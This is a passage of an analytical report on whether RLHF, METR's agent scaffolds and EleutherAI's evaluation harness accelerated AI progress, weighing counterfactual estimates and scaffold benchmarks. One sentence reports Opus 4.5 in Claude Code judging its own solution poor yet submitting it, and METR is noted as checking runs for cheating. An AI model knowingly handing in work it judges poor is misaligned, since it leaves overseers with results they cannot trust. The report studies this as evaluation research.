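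Habryka also disputed that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He wrote that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up an RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which he did not count because many of its staff came from OpenAI. The gap was actually about two and a half years, from mid-2020 to November 2022.

He recalled arguing for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He remembered Christiano answering that, if so, more people interested in capabilities would already be working on it. ChatGPT's success is a reason to be cautious about that kind of inference, because a lack of competitors can mean either that an idea has little commercial value or that others have not noticed its value yet.

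Christiano thought that ChatGPT had succeeded for other reasons. OpenAI had made an assistant for ordinary users instead of a service for developers, it was easy to try, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become since 2020. He expected that a model trained to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He thought the public would have noticed the progress sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT.

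He suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. If ChatGPT increased investment by $10 billion a year, and GPT-4 would otherwise have had the same effect three and a half months later, the extra investment comes to only about $3 billion. This calculation estimates the effect of releasing ChatGPT. It is less useful for estimating the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI also used its RLHF methods on GPT-4.

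### From billions of dollars to weeks

When pressed to explain the $10 billion figure, Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion. He estimated that it varied by about 50% from year to year, and attributed half of that variation to how well products did. Products would then explain $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT would need to account for 8–20% of that amount. He found that plausible for the biggest AI product in years.

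Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. An extra $10 billion out of $200–500 billion is an increase of 2–5%, and he was probably happy to agree to that. He guessed that such an increase would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. For the ChatGPT release as a whole, including effects other than money, he estimated one to four weeks.

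The conversion into time looks reasonable. An extra 2–5% for one year is what the field would otherwise have invested in 7 to 18 days. For the upper figure to produce a speedup of less than a week, each extra dollar has to buy less than 40% as much progress as the average dollar, which is a fairly ordinary assumption about diminishing returns. The estimate of total investment looks less reliable. Another commenter thought the large companies could not possibly use that much money and guessed about $50 billion for all of them combined. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups makes $150 billion, which raises ChatGPT's share to nearly 7%.

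Habryka still estimated a larger speedup, 8–16 weeks, which was "a good bit higher" than Christiano's one to four weeks but not enormously far from it. He thought much of the new money would go directly into building general AI, and guessed that this made it three to five times as harmful per dollar as other AI spending. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Multiplying Christiano's estimate by three to five gives 3–20 weeks, so Habryka's guessed multiplier could account for most of the remaining gap.

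| Quantity | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | Probably accepts $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Time gained from the ChatGPT release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Small | At least half |

After seeing how fast ChatGPT was gaining users, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by 50%.

Habryka and Christiano disagree more about RLHF than about ChatGPT. Habryka's figure for RLHF is half of 8–16 weeks, or one to two months. Christiano's is a small fraction of one to four weeks, which could be a day or two. The gap depends mostly on how good the next-best training method was and how long other labs would have taken to develop RLHF themselves.

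### How good was the next-best method?

Ouyang and colleagues supply the best measurements. Raters liked plain GPT-3 least, followed by GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, then a version trained to imitate the contractors' answers. They liked the RLHF version most, and in direct comparisons they preferred it to the imitation-trained model about 73% of the time. A later replication in *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) found a similar advantage for its larger RLHF models, with 6 and 20 billion parameters, which beat imitation-trained versions in more than 70% of comparisons on summarising Reddit posts.

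That suggests "nearly as well" overstates how well imitation did, though a win rate does not measure how much better the winning answers were. OpenAI's comparison also gave RLHF more data. The imitation-trained model learned from about 13,000 prompts with written answers, while the RLHF model learned from those plus rankings for 33,000 prompts. Nobody tested how well imitation would have done if the same contractors had spent all their time writing answers.

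Other groups were already working on the same problem. FLAN and T0, two collections of language tasks with instructions, appeared in 2021. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 models trained on FLAN and T0 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. But OpenAI's imitation-trained model also beat both, so some of the advantage came from OpenAI's data. Classification and question answering, which are common in such public collections, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for.

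Patel asked Schulman whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought outsiders with access to GPT-3.5 could have got "pretty close", but they would have needed several rounds of people editing the model's outputs and training it on the corrected versions, rather than a single round of training on human-written answers. He said this process looked "a bit more like RL" and would have been "non-trivial". So the best substitute for RLHF was probably a similar method, which somebody still had to develop.

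The commenters also compared two OpenAI models from before ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. One person who used the models most days saw a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a less clear one after that. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT obviously better. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, so even a careful comparison would not isolate the effect of RLHF.

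Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023, and Habryka thought it looked like a natural experiment. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as one commenter guessed, the alternative to RLHF had produced something "economically unviable". Another commenter answered that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. The evidence is weak because nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it. It still suggests a limit to average ratings, because a company may care more about one answer in a thousand that ends up in the newspapers than about a small improvement in the other 999.

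### What the delay shows

Academics were close to the basic idea. Böhm, Gao and colleagues, at universities in Germany and Israel, trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 summaries and used it to train a summariser with reinforcement learning. Their paper, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, came out in September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier work that used human judgements as rewards in translation and dialogue. OpenAI mainly added scale, with large pretrained models, tens of thousands of comparisons and several kinds of task.

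Habryka was wrong that only Anthropic had followed. In March 2022, the month of the InstructGPT paper, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) presented GopherCite, a DeepMind model trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning. It had 280 billion parameters, more than GPT-3. But the paper credits its approach to OpenAI's publications, and one of its authors, Geoffrey Irving, had led OpenAI's first RLHF work on language models. Habryka had asked for teams that were not downstream of Christiano's organisation, so GopherCite does not qualify. It is also poor evidence that OpenAI's safety team was replaceable, because DeepMind caught up with the help of that team's former leader.

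Christiano named Schulman as someone who would have done the work on RLHF. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and, as he told Patel, turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka objected that Schulman was motivated by safety and might not have worked on RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it would help sell AI. Christiano doubted this, because Schulman wants to make useful things. If Habryka is right, Schulman could have done the work in Christiano's place, but that doesn't show it would have been done without the safety community.

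The long delay can also support Christiano, who wrote that his team did RLHF "before it was a big deal commercially". A method that arrives years early speeds up little while hardly anyone has a product to use it in. In the formula L × a × g × u × e, the lead time L is long, but adoption u was close to zero until about 2022. Only the years after RLHF became commercially valuable and before another lab would have had it working count.

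The number of such years is uncertain. By 2022 several labs had large models, commercial motives and a published recipe, so a wait of five years is hard to believe. But the recipe would not have been available without OpenAI's papers, and no frontier lab is known to have built a pipeline independently by the time ChatGPT came out. A useful lead of between a few months and two years fits this record, which strongly supports the claim that somebody would have done it eventually but gives fairly weak support to the claim that it would have happened at about the same time.

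### Why the effects can add up to more than the total

Christiano had another objection to the $10 billion. OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, GPT-3 and the invention of the transformer (the design behind nearly all language models) also affected investment. He argued that if each were credited as generously as ChatGPT, their combined effects would far exceed the variation in investment they are supposed to explain.

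A commenter replied with the example of two co-founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. Each one's counterfactual effect is the whole company, so their effects add up to twice the total. Christiano gave a statistical version of this argument. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred separate causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Habryka accepted this and admitted that he had got the sum slightly wrong.

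So Habryka's figure could be right even if other causes also deserve large figures. But it could still be too high, because RLHF may well have had a substitute, unlike either founder in the example.

### The open-source libraries

RLHF needs software as well as a method, and replacements for the software are easier to date. OpenAI released code with its 2019 paper, but the public version worked only with a model of 124 million parameters, about a sixth the size of the one in the main experiments. It also couldn't collect new human comparisons during training, which had mattered for summaries. Anyone who wanted to train a large model still had to do most of the engineering.

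Havrilla and colleagues describe Leandro von Werra's library TRL as a rewrite of OpenAI's code, originally for making a model's text more positive. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the first commit was more than six years before March 2026, so within about half a year of OpenAI's release. Rewriting the small version evidently took little effort, at least for someone who had the original to work from.

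The larger-scale version took longer. CarperAI, a research lab with ties to EleutherAI and Stability AI, created the repository for its trlX library in early October 2022, about two months before ChatGPT came out. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF* says that TRL inspired trlX, which was meant to work at the scale needed to reproduce results such as OpenAI's. CarperAI wanted an open model that could follow instructions because, as the team explains in Bastian's *CarperAI wants to bring a more secure open source alternative to GPT-3*, academics, independent researchers and start-ups needed one. This motive overlaps with safety but is not the same, and the start-ups would presumably have used the model for commercial products.

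For a short time, trlX had the advantage of being able to divide models of 70 billion parameters or more across many chips, which its authors considered unprecedented for open-source RLHF. Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat the following year. In tests by trlX's own authors, trlX ran 5–7% slower than DeepSpeed-Chat on models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Users with small models lost nothing by choosing DeepSpeed-Chat, but those who needed the more advanced ways of dividing up a large model still had a reason to prefer trlX.

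The advantage did not last. Louis Castricato, who had led the CarperAI team, was working on RLHF infrastructure at EleutherAI by late 2023, according to a biography in Castricato (2023). Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the last change to trlX's code to January 2024. TRL added many of the same features and is still in active development in 2026. Hugging Face counts three million downloads of TRL a month, against about 370,000 for torchtune, 360,000 for Tinker and 100,000 for veRL. Downloads exaggerate TRL's lead in some respects, since veRL has more stars on GitHub and its developers have tested it on a model with 671 billion parameters.

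None of this shows that frontier labs used the public libraries. OpenAI and DeepMind had working pipelines before trlX existed, so trlX's net benefit to them was probably close to zero. The libraries helped academics, start-ups and hobbyists, who by 2026 had at least nine to choose from. Losing any single one would have set most of these users back by little more than the time needed to switch.

The training methods also changed. In 2023 researchers introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. GRPO, from 2024, brought back the reinforcement learning loop, but developers often use it with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, instead of human ratings. Hugging Face remarks that software designed around the original kind of reward model would have become obsolete twice. A library can therefore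 lose its lead before anyone builds an equivalent, because its users no longer need what it does.

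## Agent scaffolds: METR's own against Claude Code and Codex

The dispute over RLHF stayed open partly because nobody had tested the method against the best version of the alternative. In February 2026, METR ran something close to that test for agent scaffolds, comparing two of its own with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

### How the four scaffolds work

ReAct is the basic scaffold loop, in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. METR did not invent it; *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) credits it to Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google, and describes it as a standard agent scaffold.

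Triframe goes through three stages before every action. First, a separate call to the model, the adviser, suggests a strategy. Several parallel calls then each propose a next action. If a test has just failed, for example, one might propose rerunning it with more logging and another editing the function. Finally, parallel raters compare the proposals, and the scaffold executes only the highest-rated one. Each action takes several calls to the model, where ReAct needs one. METR first wrote Triframe for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering), and now considers it suited to reasoning models in general.

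Codex is much like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also runs a simple main loop, but the main agent can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both come with far more elaborate instructions than METR's scaffolds, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have also optimised their scaffolds for their own models, while METR has not optimised ReAct or Triframe for any company's models.

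### The February 2026 comparison

METR had already measured the time horizons of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and OpenAI's GPT-5 with Triframe. It then measured Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its test suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a standard evaluation runs each one six times. METR fits a curve that predicts success from the time a human expert needs, and the time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5 that is about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

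METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per task and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. It ran the company scaffolds on Inspect with small changes, such as messages telling the agent how much of its budget was left. It then read transcripts from tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's scaffolds. In some of these runs, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of a stray space or line break, so METR rescored those runs. It also searched all the runs for cheating.

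Neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly outperformed METR's own scaffolds. METR reports that Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and that Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

A bootstrap sample simulates running the test on a slightly different set of tasks. For a suite of 100 tasks, a program draws one at random, puts it back, and repeats until it has drawn 100. Some tasks come up two or three times, and on average about 37 never come up. The program calculates both scaffolds' scores on this sample and records which is higher. After thousands of repetitions, the share of samples each scaffold wins shows how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. When agents have attempted each task several times, the attempts are not independent, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Starace therefore keeps all the attempts at a task together,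 so drawing a task includes every attempt.

The 50.7% is the share of samples that Claude Code won, not the share of tasks, and it means that the choice of tasks could easily have put either scaffold ahead. The 14.5% leans towards Triframe, which won the other 85.5% of samples, but a difference usually counts as statistically significant only if one side wins about 97.5%.

METR worried that Claude Code and Codex might need more tokens than its own scaffolds. The score for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code was still rising somewhat as the token budget ran out, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, four times the original budget, and found that the time horizon barely changed.

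The comparison has two other limitations. GPT-5-Codex, another OpenAI version of the model, might work much better in Codex than plain GPT-5 does, although METR doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. METR's adaptations of the company scaffolds were also "still rough around the edges", and agents might have done moderately better with, for instance, an instruction not to give up early.

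The choice of which scaffolds to compare also favoured METR slightly. Its preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so METR compared each company's scaffold with whichever of its own two seemed to suit the model. But the result agrees with METR's earlier tests of Claude Code with two older Claude models and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. None showed a major improvement over METR's scaffolds.

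### What a tie implies

If METR's scaffolds perform about as well as the labs' own, a lab that switched to one would gain almost nothing. The net gain g in the formula L × a × g × u × e is then close to zero, so the lead time hardly matters. This argument is stronger than "they would have built it anyway" because the labs have already built their own scaffolds.

There could still be a small real difference even though the measured one was not significant. Suppose, generously, that Triframe made agents 2% more productive than Codex did, that this applied to half of all frontier research, that labs doing a fifth of that research adopted Triframe, and that it kept its advantage for a year. With an e of 0.5, the gain would be 365 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.37 days.

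The comparison covers scaffolds and models from 2025, but METR had been building agents since 2023, when the alternatives were worse. METR (2024) tested that earlier work on 195 tasks. A simple agent completed 5% of them with the raw version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, and 30% with the June 2023 version. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a reward model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, that picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step. These additions raised the score to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant. OpenAI's further training had added 26 points (calculated before rounding), about as much as METR's best agent gained from switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

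METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably inflates the 26 points. It also lacked full access to GPT-4, so the 8 points may understate what scaffolding could do. Even so, an outside developer who wanted a better agent would probably have gained more by waiting six months for a better-trained model than by copying METR's work. The advantage of waiting is probably larger now. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a 2026 blog post, puts growth in the time horizon at tenfold a year, or about 3.2 times in six months. METR did not expect Codex to more than double the time horizon, even for a model tailored to it.

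The 2024 report also contains the best evidence against replaceability. METR ran two well-known open-source agents, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, with the same model as its simple agent, and both did noticeably worse. METR's code may therefore have given people outside the labs a real net gain in 2023. But METR had to adapt both agents to its test environment, which may have hurt them. Its simple agent also had only a short prompt and two tools, so a competent programmer could have written something similar in days.

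Scaffolds also seem to have mattered more for weaker models. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares SWE-agent, an academic scaffold, with its stripped-down successor mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. SWE-agent scored 9.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.1 points higher with Claude 4 Sonnet.

### Later comparisons

Most later studies that compared scaffolds on the same model ran each combination once, so they could not separate the scaffold's effect from chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, avoided this by repeating runs with nothing changed. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as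 rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model altered the outcome of 26%.

No scaffold led consistently. On a larger set of 445 tasks, which four of the models attempted, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points. Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 in a version of Claude Code from a year earlier, and it passed about as many of the 45 hardest tasks as it had in the newer version.

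*SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to a frontier lab's work: 53 changes to SGLang, a program for running language models at scale. It also compared the companies' scaffolds with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line.

| Model and tasks | mini-SWE-agent | Company's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, 45 hardest tasks (Liu and Han) | 82% | 81% |
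| Opus 5.5, 391 other tasks (Liu and Han) | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 53 tasks (Williams and colleagues) | 75.5% | 73.6% |
| Opus 5, 53 tasks (Williams and colleagues) | 75.5% | 69.8% |

The largest gap in the table, for Opus 5, is three tasks out of 53. People outside the labs also have a free scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, that performs about as well as Claude Code on such tasks. The team behind SWE-bench, which is not a safety group, wrote it.

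Other studies found much larger differences. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Opus 4.5's score varies by 9.5 points between scaffolds, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on one set of bugs with SWE-agent but 34% with a general-purpose scaffold. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports substantial differences among seven scaffolds with each of three models. But Liu and Han point out that one scaffold in that project scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A bad or badly connected scaffold can greatly lower a good model's score, but the net gain depends on the differences among good scaffolds, which are mostly small.

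Starace's experiment is harder to dismiss because it tested a design loosely modelled on Triframe, with a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions in GAIA, a test for general assistants, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with this design and 56% with ReAct, after Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault. Starace had predicted that the gap would shrink for more capable models, but it did not. The gains for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

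ReAct had different tools from the other designs, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so the tools may account for some of the 28 points. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning, and a planner and a rater might partly make up for its absence. The result is still a reason not to dismiss Triframe-like designs outside programming.

How well a scaffold performs can also depend on the model. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue answers that had hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found Codex best for two models and OpenCode best for two others. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three scaffolds scored within 2 points of each other with two strong models, but these models solved at least 95% of the tasks,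 which left little room for differences. With a weaker model, Inkling, scores varied by 7.5 points. A safety group's scaffold could therefore provide a net gain for a particular model, at least until its developer fixed whatever was wrong.

### Where the result may not carry over

In METR's tests, the agents worked alone, while programmers usually use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work and giving new instructions. METR saw signs of this mismatch. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan but submitted it anyway.

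People working with an agent also care about how long they wait and how much supervision it needs. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, argue that the scaffold affects both and that pass rates measure neither. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of the time horizon, goes further and attributes much of the improvement in AI's practical usefulness during 2025 to Claude Code and Codex. Its main example is weak, because the "step-change" that users noticed in November came when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 alongside a major update to Claude Code. If the critique is right, however, the labs' scaffolds are more valuable relative to METR's, which METR designed for unattended tests, and Anthropic would have even less reason to adopt Triframe.

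A scaffold can also be better by costing less to run. Liu and Han found that the most expensive of their three scaffolds cost 8% more per task than the cheapest with Opus 5.5 on the hardest tasks, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. A scaffold that saved that much computing power could speed up research even if the pass rate stayed the same. Triframe is unlikely to do so because it makes so many calls for each action.

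The tests provide little evidence about large teams of agents that divide a project among themselves. Triframe's parallel calls all concern one agent's next action, and Claude Code's subagents had only a supporting role. The tasks are also short for this purpose, and METR considers its suite unreliable for measuring time horizons above 16 hours. A safety group that found a much better way to coordinate fifty agents over a week might produce a large net gain that none of these comparisons would have detected.

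They also don't include the strongest models of late 2026. Scaffolds could matter even less for newer models, as they did for the newer of the two Claude Sonnet models, or newer models could make good use of designs that confused earlier ones. Labs can also train a model inside their own scaffold. Liu and Han cite work in which models trained on one scaffold's transcripts lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. A lab that trains its models this way has little use for an outsider's scaffold, even a good one.

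### The 2023 argument over publishing what agents can do

In its August 2023 report, METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, left out the transcripts and design details of the agents it was testing. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano argued that the group should eventually share considerably more, including tasks, results and small design improvements. He guessed that sharing information about capabilities did 5 to 10 times more good by helping developers and governments take the right precautions than harm by speeding up AI development.

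Christiano also thought that speeding up the development of agents built from scaffolds was neutral or perhaps good. These agents work in steps that people can read and judge, and a good scaffold lets a weaker model reach a given level of ability. He considered this safer than getting the same ability from a larger model, whose workings are harder to inspect.

His other reason was the risk of an overhang, a stock of unused capability that somebody could release suddenly. Companies were spending billions on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents mattered, a small investment later could produce a big jump in capability. Finding the easy improvements early would leave fewer for later. Christiano guessed that each day of progress gained this way would slow later progress by half a day, but was open to anything from 0 to 0.9 days.

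He valued later time more highly because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study and governments would be paying more attention. If each later day is worth v days now, and the world gets back r days later for each day of acceleration, the net benefit per day of acceleration is r × v − 1. Christiano's guesses of r = 0.5 and v = 2 give zero. With v still at 2, the result is a gain of 0.8 days if r is 0.9 and a loss of 0.6 days if r is 0.2. He thought v could be much higher than 2, which would make acceleration beneficial at his guess for r. The calculation leaves out the chance that early practice with agents makes developers faster at exploiting each new model, which would lower r.

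He nevertheless strongly discouraged building better scaffolds as safety work, because capabilities researchers would already be looking for the same improvements. He noted that people had developed and explored tools like LangChain and AutoGPT independently several times before such tools worked well. This is direct evidence that the basic idea had a short lead time.

Habryka agreed that sharing the information was probably good overall, but disputed the case for agents. He expected the fastest route to be end-to-end training, in which reinforcement learning rewards a model for finishing whole tasks in complicated environments. Developers would then have less need to break tasks into readable steps, and the agents would be hard to inspect. Christiano answered that end-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences in efficacy", probably smaller than the effect of RLHF.

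Habryka was right about what would make agents better. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since, and links the faster growth to the expansion of reinforcement learning. Over the same period, simple loops did about as well as elaborate scaffolds in most tests. Christiano had given even odds that splitting a task among separate calls, each seeing only its own part, would help about as much as letting a model reason in writing. Claude Code can delegate in roughly this way and tied with ReAct, though Starace's results leave some room for doubt.

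Christiano was more accurate about what the agents would look like. He predicted that even after end-to-end training, they would work in steps that people could broadly follow and would use tools made for people. In mini-SWE-agent, models work through an ordinary command line.

Habryka's success undermines the overhang argument for publishing scaffolds, because if a better scaffold adds little, withholding it leaves little capability unused. For the same reason, his success weakens the worry that publishing scaffolds speeds up AI. The large reserve of unused capability in 2023 turned out to be in training, so better scaffolds could not have used it up.

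## EleutherAI's evaluation harness and its many equivalents

Anyone who trains a model needs to know whether the latest change improved it. Since 2021, many developers have tested this with the lm-evaluation-harness, free software from EleutherAI, the open-source collective that set out to copy GPT-3. Developers had very few other harnesses to choose from in 2021, unless their company had written its own, but they had dozens by 2026.

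### A volunteer project with mixed motives

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a Discord server. In a retrospective a year later, EleutherAI called safety research "always a primary motivation" for its work. Members who contributed their memories to the retrospective had joined for various reasons. Laurence Golding, a web developer, was bored and had seen a Reddit post. Stella Biderman, who later helped turn the group into a nonprofit, told the US Senate that its founders thought keeping GPT-3 closed was stifling both innovation and research into the technology's limitations and biases.

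Ecosyste.ms dates the harness's code repository to 28 August 2020. The first numbered release followed in September 2021 and credits 17 authors, including Golding. The first author listed is Gao, who later joined OpenAI to work on alignment.

The problem EleutherAI was solving was not specific to safety, since a company trying to sell a model has it too. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) write in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that they had often struggled to reproduce published results and to run new tests of their own. Researchers had to rewrite each benchmark's code from a paper's description, or install and debug dozens of small libraries.

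### Why one test can give two scores

In 2023 Hugging Face, which hosts open models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored much lower on the leaderboard's version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the evaluation code. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness, while Meta had adapted the original code from MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley. Hugging Face ran both, as well as Stanford's HELM harness, on the same models.

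| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B under two of the programs and lost to it under the third. All three used the same questions, with slightly different prompts and very different scoring. The original code compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. HELM checked which letter the model produced. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both letter and text.

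Weak models seem to gain from full-text scoring because they haven't learned to answer with a letter. GPT-NeoX-20B scored about 25% with the original code, the same as guessing. When EleutherAI tested that model, its largest, it had found that scoring the text of the answers instead of the letters raised MMLU results about as much as scaling from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. A developer who compared a new model with a rival's published score could easily conclude that the training had failed when only the scoring differed.

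The harness's volunteers rewrote its MMLU task to match the original code while Hugging Face was still investigating.

### How the harness works

Each task is a short configuration file that names a dataset, a template for turning each question into a prompt, a way of scoring the answer and the statistics to report. Models connect to the harness through a separate interface, which takes in text and returns either text or probabilities. Anyone who connects a new model can therefore run every existing task on it. Testing 20 models on 50 benchmarks takes 70 pieces of code this way, where it could otherwise take 1,000.

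For multiple-choice questions, the harness usually scores by likelihood. The model writes nothing. The harness feeds it the prompt x followed by a candidate answer y, made up of m tokens, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token:

log P(y|x) = log p(y₁|x) + log p(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The harness takes the candidate with the highest total probability as the model's answer. This puts long answers at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the total by another probability below one. If a two-token answer has a probability of 0.5 for each token, its total probability is 25%. A six-token answer with 0.7 for each token gets only 12%, although each of its tokens is more likely. Averaging the log probabilities per token gives −0.69 for the short answer and −0.36 for the long one, so the long one wins. The harness can make a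 similar correction by dividing the total log probability by the answer's length in bytes.

Other tasks score generated text. The model writes until it reaches a stopping point, and a filter searches the output for the answer. A correct answer in an unexpected format can count as wrong. This method is closer to how people use chatbots, and it is often the only choice for commercial models, because their makers tend to hide the probabilities. Likelihood scoring suits small models and base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, so it is particularly useful during training.

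The harness also gives each task a version number, which changes whenever an update affects the scores, and reports a standard error for most results. Scores can still differ for other reasons. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, reports that some models' translation scores dropped from 30–40 to 10–20 when the team ran them with a different software library. The harness's developers had warned of such variations.

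### Who used it to develop models

EleutherAI says in its package documentation, *lm-eval*, that dozens of organisations use the harness internally. It names NVIDIA, Cohere, BigScience, BigCode, Nous Research and Mosaic ML, all of which have trained language models. This is good evidence of adoption, although EleutherAI has an incentive to list many users and doesn't say how each one uses the harness.

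The Salamandra team used EleutherAI's harness for their main automatic tests, mostly with IberoBench, a set of tasks in Iberian languages made to run on the harness. BigScience, the international collaboration that trained the open model BLOOM, copied the harness's code in November 2021, two months after its first release, and added a way to try many prompts for each task. BigScience had many researchers and its own supercomputer time, but evidently preferred extending EleutherAI's code to starting again.

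In Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*, one of the people involved early on recalls that the leaderboard began as an internal tool for model development, to which the team hoped to send experiment results automatically. It opened to the public in 2023 and, as Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201* puts it, "quickly became the de facto standard" for open models. Hugging Face ran the tests on spare capacity in its own computing cluster, so small developers got the computing power as well as the software. Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025, after evaluating more than 11,000 models by the count in its *OpenEvals*.

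None of this measures how much faster the users improved their models. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) comes closest to describing the mechanism. The developers of this Korean model wrote their own test of 1,800 questions in 26 tasks, and they credit a cycle of testing, analysis and refinement for A.X K2 beating its predecessor on all 26. They didn't train a version without the cycle, so its share of the improvement is unknown. Their use of an in-house test also suggests that a developer can benefit from evaluation without EleutherAI's harness.

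### EleutherAI's argument for releasing its work

EleutherAI made its case for release most fully for models, in *Why Release a Large Language Model*. The paper argues that important safety research needs direct access to large models, and that GPT-3 had already shown models of that size were not catastrophically dangerous. It adds that OpenAI did over 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, since "the only secret was that it was possible". OpenAI had estimated a lead of six months at best. The paper reasons that if volunteers with donated computing power could build such a model, so could just about anyone. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and considered it futile to try to keep the technology from them. However, it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters.

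Leahy argued in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* that the spread of models like GPT-3 would "not be meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not", and that EleutherAI's biggest influence would be to give access to people with few resources, especially academics. The first claim is about companies that could afford to train their own model, while the second assumes that the release makes a large difference to people who could not.

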